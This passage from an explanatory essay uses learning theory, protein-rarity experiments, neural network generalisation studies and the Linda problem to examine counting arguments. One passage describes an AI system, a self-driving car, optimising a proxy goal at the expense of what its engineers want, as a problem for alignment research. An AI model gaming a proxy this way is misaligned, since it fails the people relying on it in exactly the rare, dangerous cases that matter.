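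A deeper problem is that simplicity depends on the language. Suppose our learner's language had a single letter for the last rule in the table. That rule fits her five observations as well as "A" does and makes the opposite prediction in every untried setting. With this letter added, the shortest rules change so that every set of predictions has the same weight as its opposite, and her average falls back to 50%. Solomonoff's weights also depend on the choice of programming language, though for any two languages they differ by no more than a fixed factor. Lattimore and Hutter admit that this matters a good deal for small problems. They expect it to stop mattering in their example once there are more than about a thousand cases, provided the language is "natural". The assumption that the language is natural partly replaces the earlier assumption about which measure to use.

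Simplicity weights therefore don't remove the need to explain successful learning. We still have to explain why so much of the world follows rules that are short in languages people find natural, and why learners prefer those rules. Natural selection could have given animals suitable preferences, and engineers choose designs that work. Experiments that draw neural networks at random can measure the preferences the networks start with. But mathematics alone can't prove that the world is simple enough to learn about. If we expect simple rules to keep working because they have worked so far, we are assuming that the future will resemble the past, which David Hume questioned in the eighteenth century.

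### How many examples are enough?

A different kind of theorem tells a learner how much evidence she needs. It belongs to the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. Suppose she has a finite list of hypotheses and picks one that fits all her examples. A standard result is that she has enough examples if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

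Here *m* is the number of examples, *H* is the list of hypotheses, |*H*| is its length and ln is the natural logarithm. She will accept an error rate of up to *ε* (epsilon) and a risk of up to *δ* (delta) of getting a misleading sample. If she has at least *m* random examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every hypothesis on the list that fits them all has an error rate of *ε* or less.

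The proof is short. A hypothesis with an error rate above *ε* has a chance of less than (1 − *ε*)^*m* of fitting all *m* random examples, which is less than e^(−*εm*). The chance that at least one such hypothesis on the list fits them all is therefore less than |*H*|e^(−*εm*). Setting this bound equal to *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

With a million hypotheses, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, a learner needs 369 examples. With a million times as many hypotheses, she would need 645. Doubling the number of hypotheses always adds about 14 examples. So even if almost all of a million hypotheses are false, a few hundred examples can rule out the bad ones. The size of a hypothesis space is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the truth in it, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of that size.

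If the list contains every possible wiring of 20 switches, even the logarithm of its length is enormous. The formula then gives 14.5 million examples, about fourteen times the number of settings, so the learner might as well try every setting. A bound that depends on the logarithm is useful only if she has already ruled out nearly all possible functions, which requires an inductive bias.

The formula is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, even though it also holds in a world of noise. Suppose a coin toss decided the lamp's state for each of the million or so settings of the 20 switches. The chance that any of a million hypotheses would fit 369 different settings would be about one in 10¹⁰⁵, so a learner would almost certainly find that none of the hypotheses on her list worked. If one does fit, that is strong evidence that the world isn't noise, unless she was certain beforehand that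 it was.

She can succeed only if her list includes a good hypothesis. If the lamp also depends on the time of day, and none of her hypotheses mention it, probably none will fit. The examples must also be random draws from the same source as the cases she will face later. This assumption rules out a possibility that Smithson raised against Huemer, that a pattern has held until now but is about to stop.

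The same proof works for an infinite list of hypotheses if they have unequal weights that add up to at most one. The learner replaces ln |*H*| with ln (1/*P*(*h*)), where *P*(*h*) is the weight of the hypothesis she picks. If each bit of length halves the weight, a rule 20 bits long needs 370 examples, almost the same number as choosing from a million hypotheses, and longer rules need more.

Goldblum and colleagues use a related bound, which also covers hypotheses that fit imperfectly, to show how little harm a long list can do. Suppose an engineer chooses the best of 100 million models by testing them all on the same 20,000 examples. One might expect the winner to owe its score largely to luck. But by their formula, with 99% confidence, its true error rate is at most 2.4 percentage points above the rate in the test. (They give the figure as 3.4.)

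### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

These formulas cover the number of examples needed, but not the time it takes to search for a hypothesis that fits them, which can be prohibitive even when examples are plentiful. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that this search time makes it "intrinsically computationally intractable" to create systems with human-like or human-level cognition. A problem is intractable, roughly, if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could handle large cases. They concluded that any AI systems built in the next few decades would be "decoys" at best.

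They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in various situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program that fits in her computer's memory and does better than chance at choosing something a person might do. The margin over chance can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly, and she only has to find such a program some of the time.

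The proof uses another problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable under widely held assumptions. The problem is to determine, from samples of inputs with yes/no labels, which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem, she could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program beat chance, the labels would be predictable. If not, they almost certainly wouldn't be. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible if the assumptions are true.

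Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the flaw in the proof to a mismatch between two kinds of data. Dr Ingenia starts with data on human behaviour, but Hirahara's samples can come from any source that a computer can imitate efficiently, including one that scrambles its inputs with a cryptographic code. A method that worked on human behaviour might well fail on such samples, so it needn't solve Hirahara's problem. The proof does establish that no fast method learns from every such source, but computer scientists already knew that.

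Guerzhoy also tests whether the proof proves too much. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify them, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

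This objection seems decisive against the claimed proof. It doesn't show that human-like AI is possible, and Guerzhoy says so. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias suits that behaviour. He considers whether some human behaviour might be unlearnable, as when a person encrypts a message with a secret key. Nobody could learn to predict the result without the key, but failing to predict it would tell us little about the prospects for AI.

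Gyges calls the claim a counting argument, citing an estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. This is only partly right, because a counting argument starts from what is true of most of a space, whereas this proof concerns the worst case and needs only one unlearnable source. The proof therefore gives even less reason to expect failure in a particular case. Similarly, even if no program can open every safe quickly, a safe with the key left in the lock may still be easy to open.

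Assumptions about the source of the data can also change the worst case. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that learning some sets of hypotheses takes exponentially many examples in standard PAC theory, but only a reasonable time if an efficient program could have produced the inputs. This shows that worst cases can depend on data nobody would ever encounter. It doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, because their hard cases already come from efficient programs.

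In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either their evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident or the assumptions behind the theory of intractability are wrong. This argument counts against the main claim that creating human-like minds is intractable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from samples of behaviour, because evolution didn't imitate people who already existed.

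Dr Ingenia's target is low enough to compare with existing systems. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply, so a program that gives a human-like answer even one time in a hundred does far better than chance. Chatbots easily manage this in ordinary conversation, and Gyges points out that a phone's autocorrect beats chance too. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that systems which look human-like do badly in more rigorous tests, and that performance can't keep up as situations become more complex. AI has since become much more capable, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, count mathematical reasoning among its most impressive achievements. This progress is evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' extension of their conclusion to problem-solving and reasoning. It doesn't settle whether AI is human-like, because a program can prove theorems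 without thinking as people do.

### From some requirements to others

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use learning theory more constructively. Engineers train an AI system on a measurable goal that stands in for what they want, and the system may get better at that goal without getting better at what they want. For example, engineers may train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers. The car can then score higher by copying routine driving slightly better, even if it handles rare hazards much worse.

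The "Aligned-PAC" framework, published in October 2026, replaces a single goal with a large collection of requirements. Each has its own measure of failure, set of situations and threshold for acceptable failure. A car might have to imitate human drivers reasonably well on ordinary roads and also keep its collision rate low in a set of dangerous situations. Exceeding the first requirement can't make up for failing the second. Training uses some of the requirements, and the question is whether the system will also meet others from the same collection.

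A fairly small test is provably enough for a finished system. Suppose failure is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and we want to detect any system whose failure exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of the requirements. If we draw 185 fresh requirements at random and try the system in 35 random situations for each, a system that bad has at most a 1% chance of passing every requirement. A system that passes isn't necessarily 99% likely to be good, because that also depends on the mix of candidates, as it did for perfect scores in the yes/no test.

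This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible systems or goals. The number of systems would matter if engineers used the test to choose among them. By the same reasoning as in the finite-hypothesis bound, a test that had to be safe for a million candidates at once would need 737 requirements instead of 185.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements that the latest model violates, then combines the models from all the rounds. They prove that the combination meets every training requirement, assuming that some single model could meet them all by a margin and that each round finds a nearly best model for the current weights. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 99% confidence, their theorem requires about 37,000 rounds, though fewer may well be enough in practice.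 The guarantee applies to the average over the combined models, so some individual models may still fail.

They leave open how many training requirements a system must meet before it is likely to meet new ones. Their answer for finished systems assumes that the test situations resemble those the system will face in use, and that the requirements capture what people want. They suggest that an AI system could help write the requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the system under test. For example, a self-driving car could pass all 185 tests in a collection that omits level crossings and still stop on a railway line.

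## Experiments that draw designs at random

People who use the five-step argument usually guess how small the target is. For some proteins and neural networks, researchers have measured its size by making designs at random, testing them and counting the ones that work. The number of designs they test limits how small a share they can measure. If none of a trillion random designs works, the working share is probably below about three in a trillion, but it could be one in 10¹³ or one in 10¹⁰⁰.

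### Proteins that bind ATP

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Cells use twenty kinds, so there are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible chains of 80. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak describe making six trillion of these chains at random to look for ones that bind to ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells.

Each chain stayed attached to the strand of RNA that encoded it. Keefe and Szostak passed the mixture over a column with ATP fixed to it, kept the chains that stuck, copied their RNA and made new protein from the copies. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that 6.2% of the chains stuck after eight rounds. The experiment yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, which seemed unrelated to one another or to any known protein.

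Four in six trillion is about one in 1.5 trillion. Keefe and Szostak put the working share higher, at about one in 10¹¹, presumably to allow for binders lost along the way. Szostak gave the same figure to ASBMB Today. If it is right, some 10⁹³ of the possible chains bind ATP, which is an enormous number even though it is a tiny share of them. Finding binders took surprisingly little selection, since going from one in 10¹¹ to 6.2% in eight rounds requires raising their share only about seventeenfold per round on average.

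Brem points out that the early binders seemed to use their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so proteins alone may succeed less often. She also applies the estimate to "any given biological activity", a much broader claim than a test of one fairly easy task can establish.

### An enzyme at one in 10⁷⁷

In 2004 the molecular biologist Douglas Axe published a far smaller estimate for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and similar antibiotics. Nobody could make enough random chains to find something that rare, so he started from an existing enzyme and damaged it.

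*Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critique on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, explains Axe's procedure. He took a stretch of 153 amino acids in an enzyme and altered it so that it could barely keep bacteria alive on a low dose of antibiotic. He then scrambled ten positions at a time, in four places, using only amino acids that suited the enzyme's pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling parts. In two of the places, about three in 10,000 scrambled versions still worked. In the third, one in 100,000 did. He found none in the fourth, so the share there was below about two in 100,000.

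Taken together, these rates are what we would expect if 38% of the permitted amino acids were acceptable at each position. For the whole stretch, that gives

$$0.38^{153} \approx 10^{-64}.$$

Axe then allowed for how few chains have a suitable pattern, and for other protein shapes that might do the same job. He concluded that as few as one chain in 10⁷⁷ may work.

Axe's figure differs from Keefe and Szostak's by 66 orders of magnitude. Length explains only a little of the gap. If the share of ATP binders fell by the same factor with each added amino acid, it would be one in 10²¹ for chains of 153. The task matters more, because an enzyme has to hold a molecule in the right position and break a particular bond, while a binder only has to hold the molecule. Keefe and Szostak also counted successes, whereas Axe extrapolated from forty positions to 153, which magnifies small errors. If half of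 the permitted amino acids were acceptable at each position, instead of 38%, the result would be 10⁻⁴⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶⁴.

The Panda's Thumb objects mainly to the weakened starting point. The machine described earlier runs if any fifteen of its twenty parts work. An engineer who began with five parts already broken would find that breaking any other part stopped it, and might conclude that the machine needs every part. Axe weakened the enzyme because he wanted to know what an enzyme needs to function at all, and a healthy one would have hidden much of the damage. But a protein close to failure may well be a poor guide to how many other proteins would work.

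Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, argues that experiments near a natural enzyme are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how common working chains are, because chains close to one tolerate changes unusually well. He works at the Biologic Institute, as Axe did. For the complete enzyme of 263 amino acids, he calculates that at most one chain in 10¹⁴⁶ works. He reports that this limit rises to one in 10¹¹⁹ if a damaged enzyme tolerates half of all further changes instead of a third.

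Other experiments that started from working proteins also disagree with one another. The Panda's Thumb cites estimates of one in 10²⁴ for an enzyme of 93 amino acids and one in 10⁶³ for another protein of 92. Complex enzymes are probably much rarer than ATP binders, but we shouldn't put much confidence in any of these exponents.

### Random genes in living cells

A protein may more easily be useful in a living cell, where it has machinery to work with. Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, tested this with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. They put about 100 million random genes, each 150 DNA letters long, into the bacteria and exposed the cells to the virus. They then moved the random genes from the survivors into fresh cells and repeated the test, to exclude bacteria that had survived because of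 a mutation elsewhere in their DNA. They identified 358 protective genes, or about one in 280,000.

A second library of the same size produced 4,516 hits, or about one in 22,000. Its genes could encode only nine of the twenty amino acids, mostly water-repelling ones. The target was the same in both experiments, but the researchers changed the probability of drawing each sequence, and the hit rate rose more than tenfold.

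None of the eight genes studied in detail attacked the virus. Four set off a stress response that covers the cell in slime, which makes it harder for the virus to attach. The other four made the cell produce less of the protein that the virus attaches to, and at least two of these worked as RNA, without making any protein. The bacteria could already make slime and control how much of the protein they produced, so the random genes only had to disturb these existing systems in a useful way.

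| Function | Length | Estimated working share | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect *E. coli* from a virus, nine amino acids | about 50 amino acids | 1 in 22,000 | counting random genes |
| Protect *E. coli* from a virus, all twenty | about 50 amino acids | 1 in 280,000 | counting random genes |
| Bind ATP | 80 amino acids | 1 in 10¹¹ | counting random chains |
| Break down penicillin | 153 amino acids | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | extrapolating from a damaged enzyme |

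Whether random genes can simply help bacteria grow is more controversial. A 2017 experiment suggested that up to a quarter of them did. *A novel type of colistin resistance genes selected from random sequence space* describes that result as most likely an artifact. The ring of DNA that carried the genes was itself a burden on the bacteria, so a gene could seem helpful by interfering with it.

In *A Reassessment of Positive Growth Effects of Expressed Random Sequence Clones*, Künzel, Borish and colleagues (2026) grew 64 of the original random genes in competition with the carrier and with disabled versions of it. The carrier was indeed a burden, but several random genes beat even its disabled versions, and still did after the researchers removed the harmful genes from the mixture. Two genes that had seemed helpful were harmful in fresh cells, probably because the original cells had mutated.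 The team chose the 64 genes to include good, neutral and bad ones, so the results show that some random genes help, but not how many.

*Expression of Random Sequences and de novo Evolved Genes From the Mouse* reports that 53% of human cell lines carrying random sequences lost ground in a growth competition, while about 8% gained. So a random addition to a cell is more likely to hurt than to help, but the chance that it helps is far higher than one in 10⁷⁷.

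Miller replies that random libraries have produced only simple functions, such as binding, and never a real enzyme that positions a molecule precisely and changes it. Frumkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random proteins broke ATP down. That goes beyond binding, though it is still a simple reaction. Miller's distinction seems reasonable, and it means that a density measured for one function is little guide to proteins in general.

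### From rare proteins to a designer

Creationists have used such figures to argue that evolution could not have produced proteins. Stephen Meyer, a leading advocate of intelligent design, cited Axe's work in 2004 and took one in 10⁷⁷ as the probability of finding a working protein. William Dembski cited the same work in an expert report for the Dover trial, which concerned the teaching of intelligent design in a Pennsylvania school district. He wrote that the work put functional proteins "unequivocally beyond Darwinian explanation".

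The arithmetic is correct if evolution draws proteins at random. Frumkin and colleagues mention an estimate that about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. If each had tried one random protein chain, the chance that any hit a target with odds of one in 10⁷⁷ would be about one in 10³⁷. But the assumption of random draws is step 4 of the argument, that nothing favours the target, and biologists reject it for living things.

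Natural selection mostly starts from proteins that already work. Gyges gives the example of the two proteins that let people see red and green, which are about 96% identical. Each has about 360 amino acids, so a random draw would have to pick the green one from about 10⁴⁶⁸ possible chains of that length. Turning the red protein into the green one takes about fifteen changes.

A low density doesn't rule out paths of this kind, even if Axe was right. Suppose six amino acids are permitted at each of his 153 positions and 38% of them, on average, are acceptable. That is about 2.3 per position, or 1.3 besides the one already there. The enzyme would then have about 200 working neighbours one change away, even though only one in 10⁶⁴ chains in the region around it works.

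Neighbouring designs also have to lead to useful ones, and the density can't show whether they do. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review experiments that test this. They report that rugged fitness landscapes, where many routes are blocked, can still have broadly accessible peaks. They also report that about 10% of random DNA sequences work as promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and that about 60% do after a single mutation.

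Miller accepts that selection would have to explore only a tiny fraction of the possible chains if it followed a continuous path of working proteins. He concludes that explaining the origin of many proteins requires identifying such paths and the ancestral proteins they connect. This is a much better challenge than the number of possible chains, because it is about what evolution does. Biologists have to meet it case by case, by reconstructing ancestral proteins and testing the steps between them.

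The first proteins are a harder case, because selection needs something that already copies itself. A random draw may be a reasonable model for part of how they arose, and it matters a lot how common simple functions are among random chains. At Keefe and Szostak's rate, a few hundred billion random chains would probably include one that binds ATP. According to ASBMB Today, Szostak thinks useful functions arose before chains were long enough to fold.

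*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* agrees with Meyer that working molecules are a small fraction of the possible ones and that their existence needs explaining. It disagrees with him about the question to ask, which it says is whether chemistry on the early Earth could have produced them. It therefore accepts the explanatory reading without predicting failure. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* goes further and dismisses numbers such as 20¹⁰⁰ as "straw men", because it calculates that evolution may already have tried most kinds of sequence. This seems too optimistic for any particular function, given how few of Keefe and Szostak's six trillion chains could bind ATP.

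### Dawkins's phrase

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of small steps in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". It has 28 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are

$$27^{28} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{40}$$

possible strings. A computer that typed a billion random strings per second would need, on average, more than ten trillion times the age of the universe to produce this one.

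Dawkins's program started with a random string and made many copies of it, with occasional errors. It kept the copy most like the target phrase, copied that one, and so on. In the three runs he describes, it reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

He doesn't give the settings, but plausible ones show why it is so fast. Suppose each generation has 100 copies and each letter has a 5% chance of being redrawn at random. Early on, nearly every generation contains a copy with one more correct letter. The last letter takes the longest, about 21 generations, because a copy has to redraw it correctly while leaving the other 27 right, which happens about once in 2,000 copies. Adding the expected waits for all the letters gives at most about 80 generations, or 8,000 strings.

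The program succeeds because it gives credit for partial matches. If it gave credit only for the complete phrase, it could not choose among the copies until one was perfect, and would be back to searching 10⁴⁰ strings. If it gave credit only for complete words, it would still have to find METHINKS all at once. There are 27⁸, or about 280 billion, strings of eight characters, so that word is about as rare as Keefe and Szostak's ATP binders.

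Dawkins admitted that his example is misleading in an important way. The program favors half-right sentences, which are of no use to anyone, because it compares every copy with a stored phrase. Natural selection has no distant goal and can favor only what is useful now. So the example shows that a search can succeed even when there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings, but it can't show that proteins or eyes have useful intermediate stages.

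### Why neural networks ought to fail

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little, in whatever direction reduces the errors on a set of examples. This method is called gradient descent. Engineers mostly use a version called stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Generalisation means getting the right answer on cases that were not among the examples. A network that fits its examples but fails on other cases has overfitted.

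In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parody an argument about the goals of AI systems by using a counting argument to reach the plainly false conclusion that networks should always overfit. In the parody, a network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but to overfit it only has to match the examples and can do almost anything elsewhere. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

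Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that assign a sum to every pair is therefore

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The network trained on 992 pairs. That leaves about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions that get every training example right.

Belrose and Pope say their software could not compute the share of these functions that get more than half of the remaining pairs right, because it was too small. We can estimate it with logarithms. There are at most 2^*N* ways to choose which of the *N* remaining pairs a function gets right, and the chance of being right on a particular half of them is 19,999^(−*N*/2). With *N* close to 100 million, the share comes to about one in 10^185,000,000, yet the network learned to add numbers it had not been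 trained on.

As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the calculation assumes that all functions are equally likely. Networks can compute the bad functions it counts. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks on their examples as usual, but also rewarded them for mistakes on a separate set of cases. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all of the training examples right but, on new cases with two possible answers, were right less than 53% of the time. An ordinary network trained on the same examples scored 98.5%.

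The poisoned networks' weights were also quite close to those that ordinary training found. So a network can be near a good solution and still be bad, and something must keep training away from the bad solutions nearby. It could be gradient descent, or bad solutions may take up little of the space of possible weights.

### Guess and check

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can leave out gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes a method called "guess and check", in which researchers draw all the weights at random from some distribution, check whether the network fits the training examples closely enough, and draw again if it doesn't. Which networks are kept still depends on the examples, but nothing favours one fitting network over another.

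The lamp with three switches is simple enough that this can be done exactly. Its learner had tried five of the eight switch settings, and eight wirings were consistent with what she saw. A network with one unit can attempt the same problem. It adds a number *a* if switch A is up, *b* if B is up and *c* if C is up, then adds a constant *d*, and predicts that the lamp is on if the total is above zero. If each of the four numbers can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and ten of them fit all five observations.

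| Lamp with only A, only B, only C up | Rule | Weight settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on, off, off | A | 7 |
| off, off, off | A and (B or C) | 1 |
| on, on, off | A or (B and not C) | 1 |
| on, off, on | A or (C and not B) | 1 |
| the four other wirings | | 0 |

"The lamp follows switch A" is one of eight possible wirings, but it accounts for 70% of the weight settings. This is because, as long as *a* is large enough, *b*, *c* and *d* can take several values without changing any prediction. "A and (B or C)" requires a precise balance, which only *a* = 2, *b* = *c* = 1 and *d* = −2 provides.

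One unit can't compute the other four wirings, so this example is too easy. Large networks can compute almost anything, as the poisoned ones show, and we can learn only from experiments how often random weights would do so.

In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that real neural networks found by guess and check generalise well. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the examples, those that generalise well take up much more room than those that generalise badly. *Neural Redshift* (2024) repeated their result with a different measure of error, but the result disappeared with a network that the researchers had designed to have no preference for simple functions. This is good evidence that the preference comes from how the network turns weights into functions.

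In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that their guess-and-check networks did worse than networks trained by gradient descent. They attributed Chiang's more favourable result to the way his team had set the starting weights and measured error. But Peleg and Hein's experiments were very small, with two classes of image and at most 32 training examples. Guess and check can't handle many more examples than that, because a network that got each one right by coin flip would fit all 32 only about once in four billion draws.

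In 2021, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues trained the same kind of network many times by gradient descent and recorded how often it learned each function. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the same examples would produce each one. The two frequencies agreed well, which suggests that gradient descent behaves much like a random draw from the weight settings that fit. However, the estimates relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which real networks may not follow closely.

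### More examples, better random networks

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found a way to study larger training sets without waiting for lucky draws. They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

The Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics, was used to estimate how many settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. It moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and each visit to a combination of accuracies adds a penalty that makes a return less likely. More common combinations build up larger penalties, until the algorithm visits all of them about equally often. The penalties then show how common each combination is. The longest of these calculations took nearly four weeks.

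The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network on two sets of images, handwritten digits and clothing. Both have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The "random" column gives the most common test accuracy among settings that get every training example right.

| Images | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
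| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 examples, most settings that fit are bad, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With 600 examples, a typical setting that fits identifies digits correctly three times out of four, although it wasn't chosen for its performance on new images. Pakman and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier experiments disagreed. Peleg and Hein had used very few examples, while a group that used many more found that typical networks often did as well as trained ones, or better.

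The gap didn't always shrink. For a deeper network on the digits, it rose from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. These networks are tiny compared with modern AI systems, and engineers don't normally restrict weights to two values. The experiment supports the idea that the weights themselves are biased toward good solutions, but gradient descent still contributed something at every size tested.

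### Counting weights and counting functions

The parody fails because it counts functions, while a random draw of weights is far more likely to produce some functions than others. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay made this point. Implementing a simple function requires fixing only some of the weights, and the rest can take any values. If one function requires fixing 20 bits out of 100 and another requires fixing 50, the first has 2⁸⁰ settings and the second has 2⁵⁰, so the first is about a billion times more likely.

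This also explains how 992 examples could be enough to learn addition. Suppose only one weight setting in 10¹⁸ computes it exactly. Guess and check would then need at most about 10¹⁸ draws on average, because a network that adds correctly fits any set of examples. This amounts to choosing from a list of roughly 10¹⁸ candidates, however many functions the network could compute. By the formula for finite lists of hypotheses, with some allowance for unlucky draws, about 970 random examples are enough to give 99% confidence of at least 95% accuracy on new sums. Nobody has measured the actual share of weight settings that compute addition, but learning would still work if it were extremely small. If all functions were equally likely, the share would be one in 10⁴³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁸²⁸, and 992 examples would be useless.

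A defender of counting arguments can therefore say that the parody merely counted the wrong things. One commenter asked what the counting still contributes once simpler functions get more weight. Another answered that every count needs some measure. Both are right, so "there are more functions that overfit" is not evidence about training unless we also know which measure training resembles.

Training starts from randomly drawn weights, and the weights determine the function. That is a good reason to put the equal probabilities on the weights here, and it is why Huemer's rule would also put them there. Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, but Huemer's version of it gives roughly the right answer in this case.

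Even so, random weights can be drawn from different distributions, and the choice affects which functions are likely. In 2025 Mingard, Louis and colleagues showed that, for networks with the usual range of starting weights, the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. When they drew the weights from a much wider range, small changes in the input produced large changes in the output, the bias towards simple functions weakened, and the networks generalised worse.

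The preference for simple functions also helps only if the data have a simple pattern. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels. No setting of the weights could do better than chance on new images labelled that way. Pakman and colleagues argue for this reason that simplicity explains more than volume does. A network has its preference for simple functions before it sees any examples, but whether most of the weight settings that fit the examples also work on new ones depends on what the network has to learn.

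## What studies of human judgement and published research have found

Researchers can draw proteins and network weights at random, but psychologists have to study the beliefs people already hold. They can only ask questions and count the right answers, and the count means little without a baseline. If people do worse than an ideal reasoner, this shows only that they could do better. If they do no better than chance, their answers may have no connection to the facts, as assumed in step 4 of the five-step argument. If they do worse than chance, something is making wrong answers more likely.

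### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a famous experiment on errors of judgement. The two psychologists described to 142 undergraduates a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The psychologists then asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

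Most of the students (85%) chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be the more probable option, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Most of the counts discussed so far depend on a choice of measure, but this comparison doesn't, because no measure gives part of a set more weight than the whole.

The students also did far worse than chance. If they had all tossed coins, the probability of so many wrong answers would have been about one in 10¹⁸. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the errors to people judging probability by resemblance. When they asked another group how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. When students ranked a longer list of statements about her, the average rankings for probability and resemblance were almost identical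 (correlation 0.98).

Tversky and Kahneman then tried several ways of making the mistake easier to notice.

| Version of the problem | Broke the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Undergraduates rank eight statements about Linda | 89% |
| Undergraduates choose between the two statements | 85% |
| Undergraduates rate "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against the feminist bank teller | 57% |
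| Undergraduates choose which statement to bet on | 56% |
| Graduate students with several statistics courses rate the two statements | 36% |

Expertise in the subject didn't help. Doctors ranked the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lungs by how likely they were. Across problems of this kind, an average of 91% thought that a typical symptom together with a very unusual one was more likely than the unusual one alone.

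### Counting women like Linda

These results show an error only if people understood the question as Tversky and Kahneman meant it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many did not. People don't need the description of Linda to answer if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, but they normally expect what they are told to be relevant. They may therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case the feminist bank teller is a sensible choice.

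To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 18 students the problem and then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Fifteen of them broke the rule. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

Far fewer people broke the rule when they were asked for frequencies. When students read about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in another. Part of the improvement came from asking for estimates rather than rankings. But when another group read about the same 200 women and estimated probabilities for one of them, 16 of 24 still broke the rule. The word "probability" therefore seems to have caused many of the errors.

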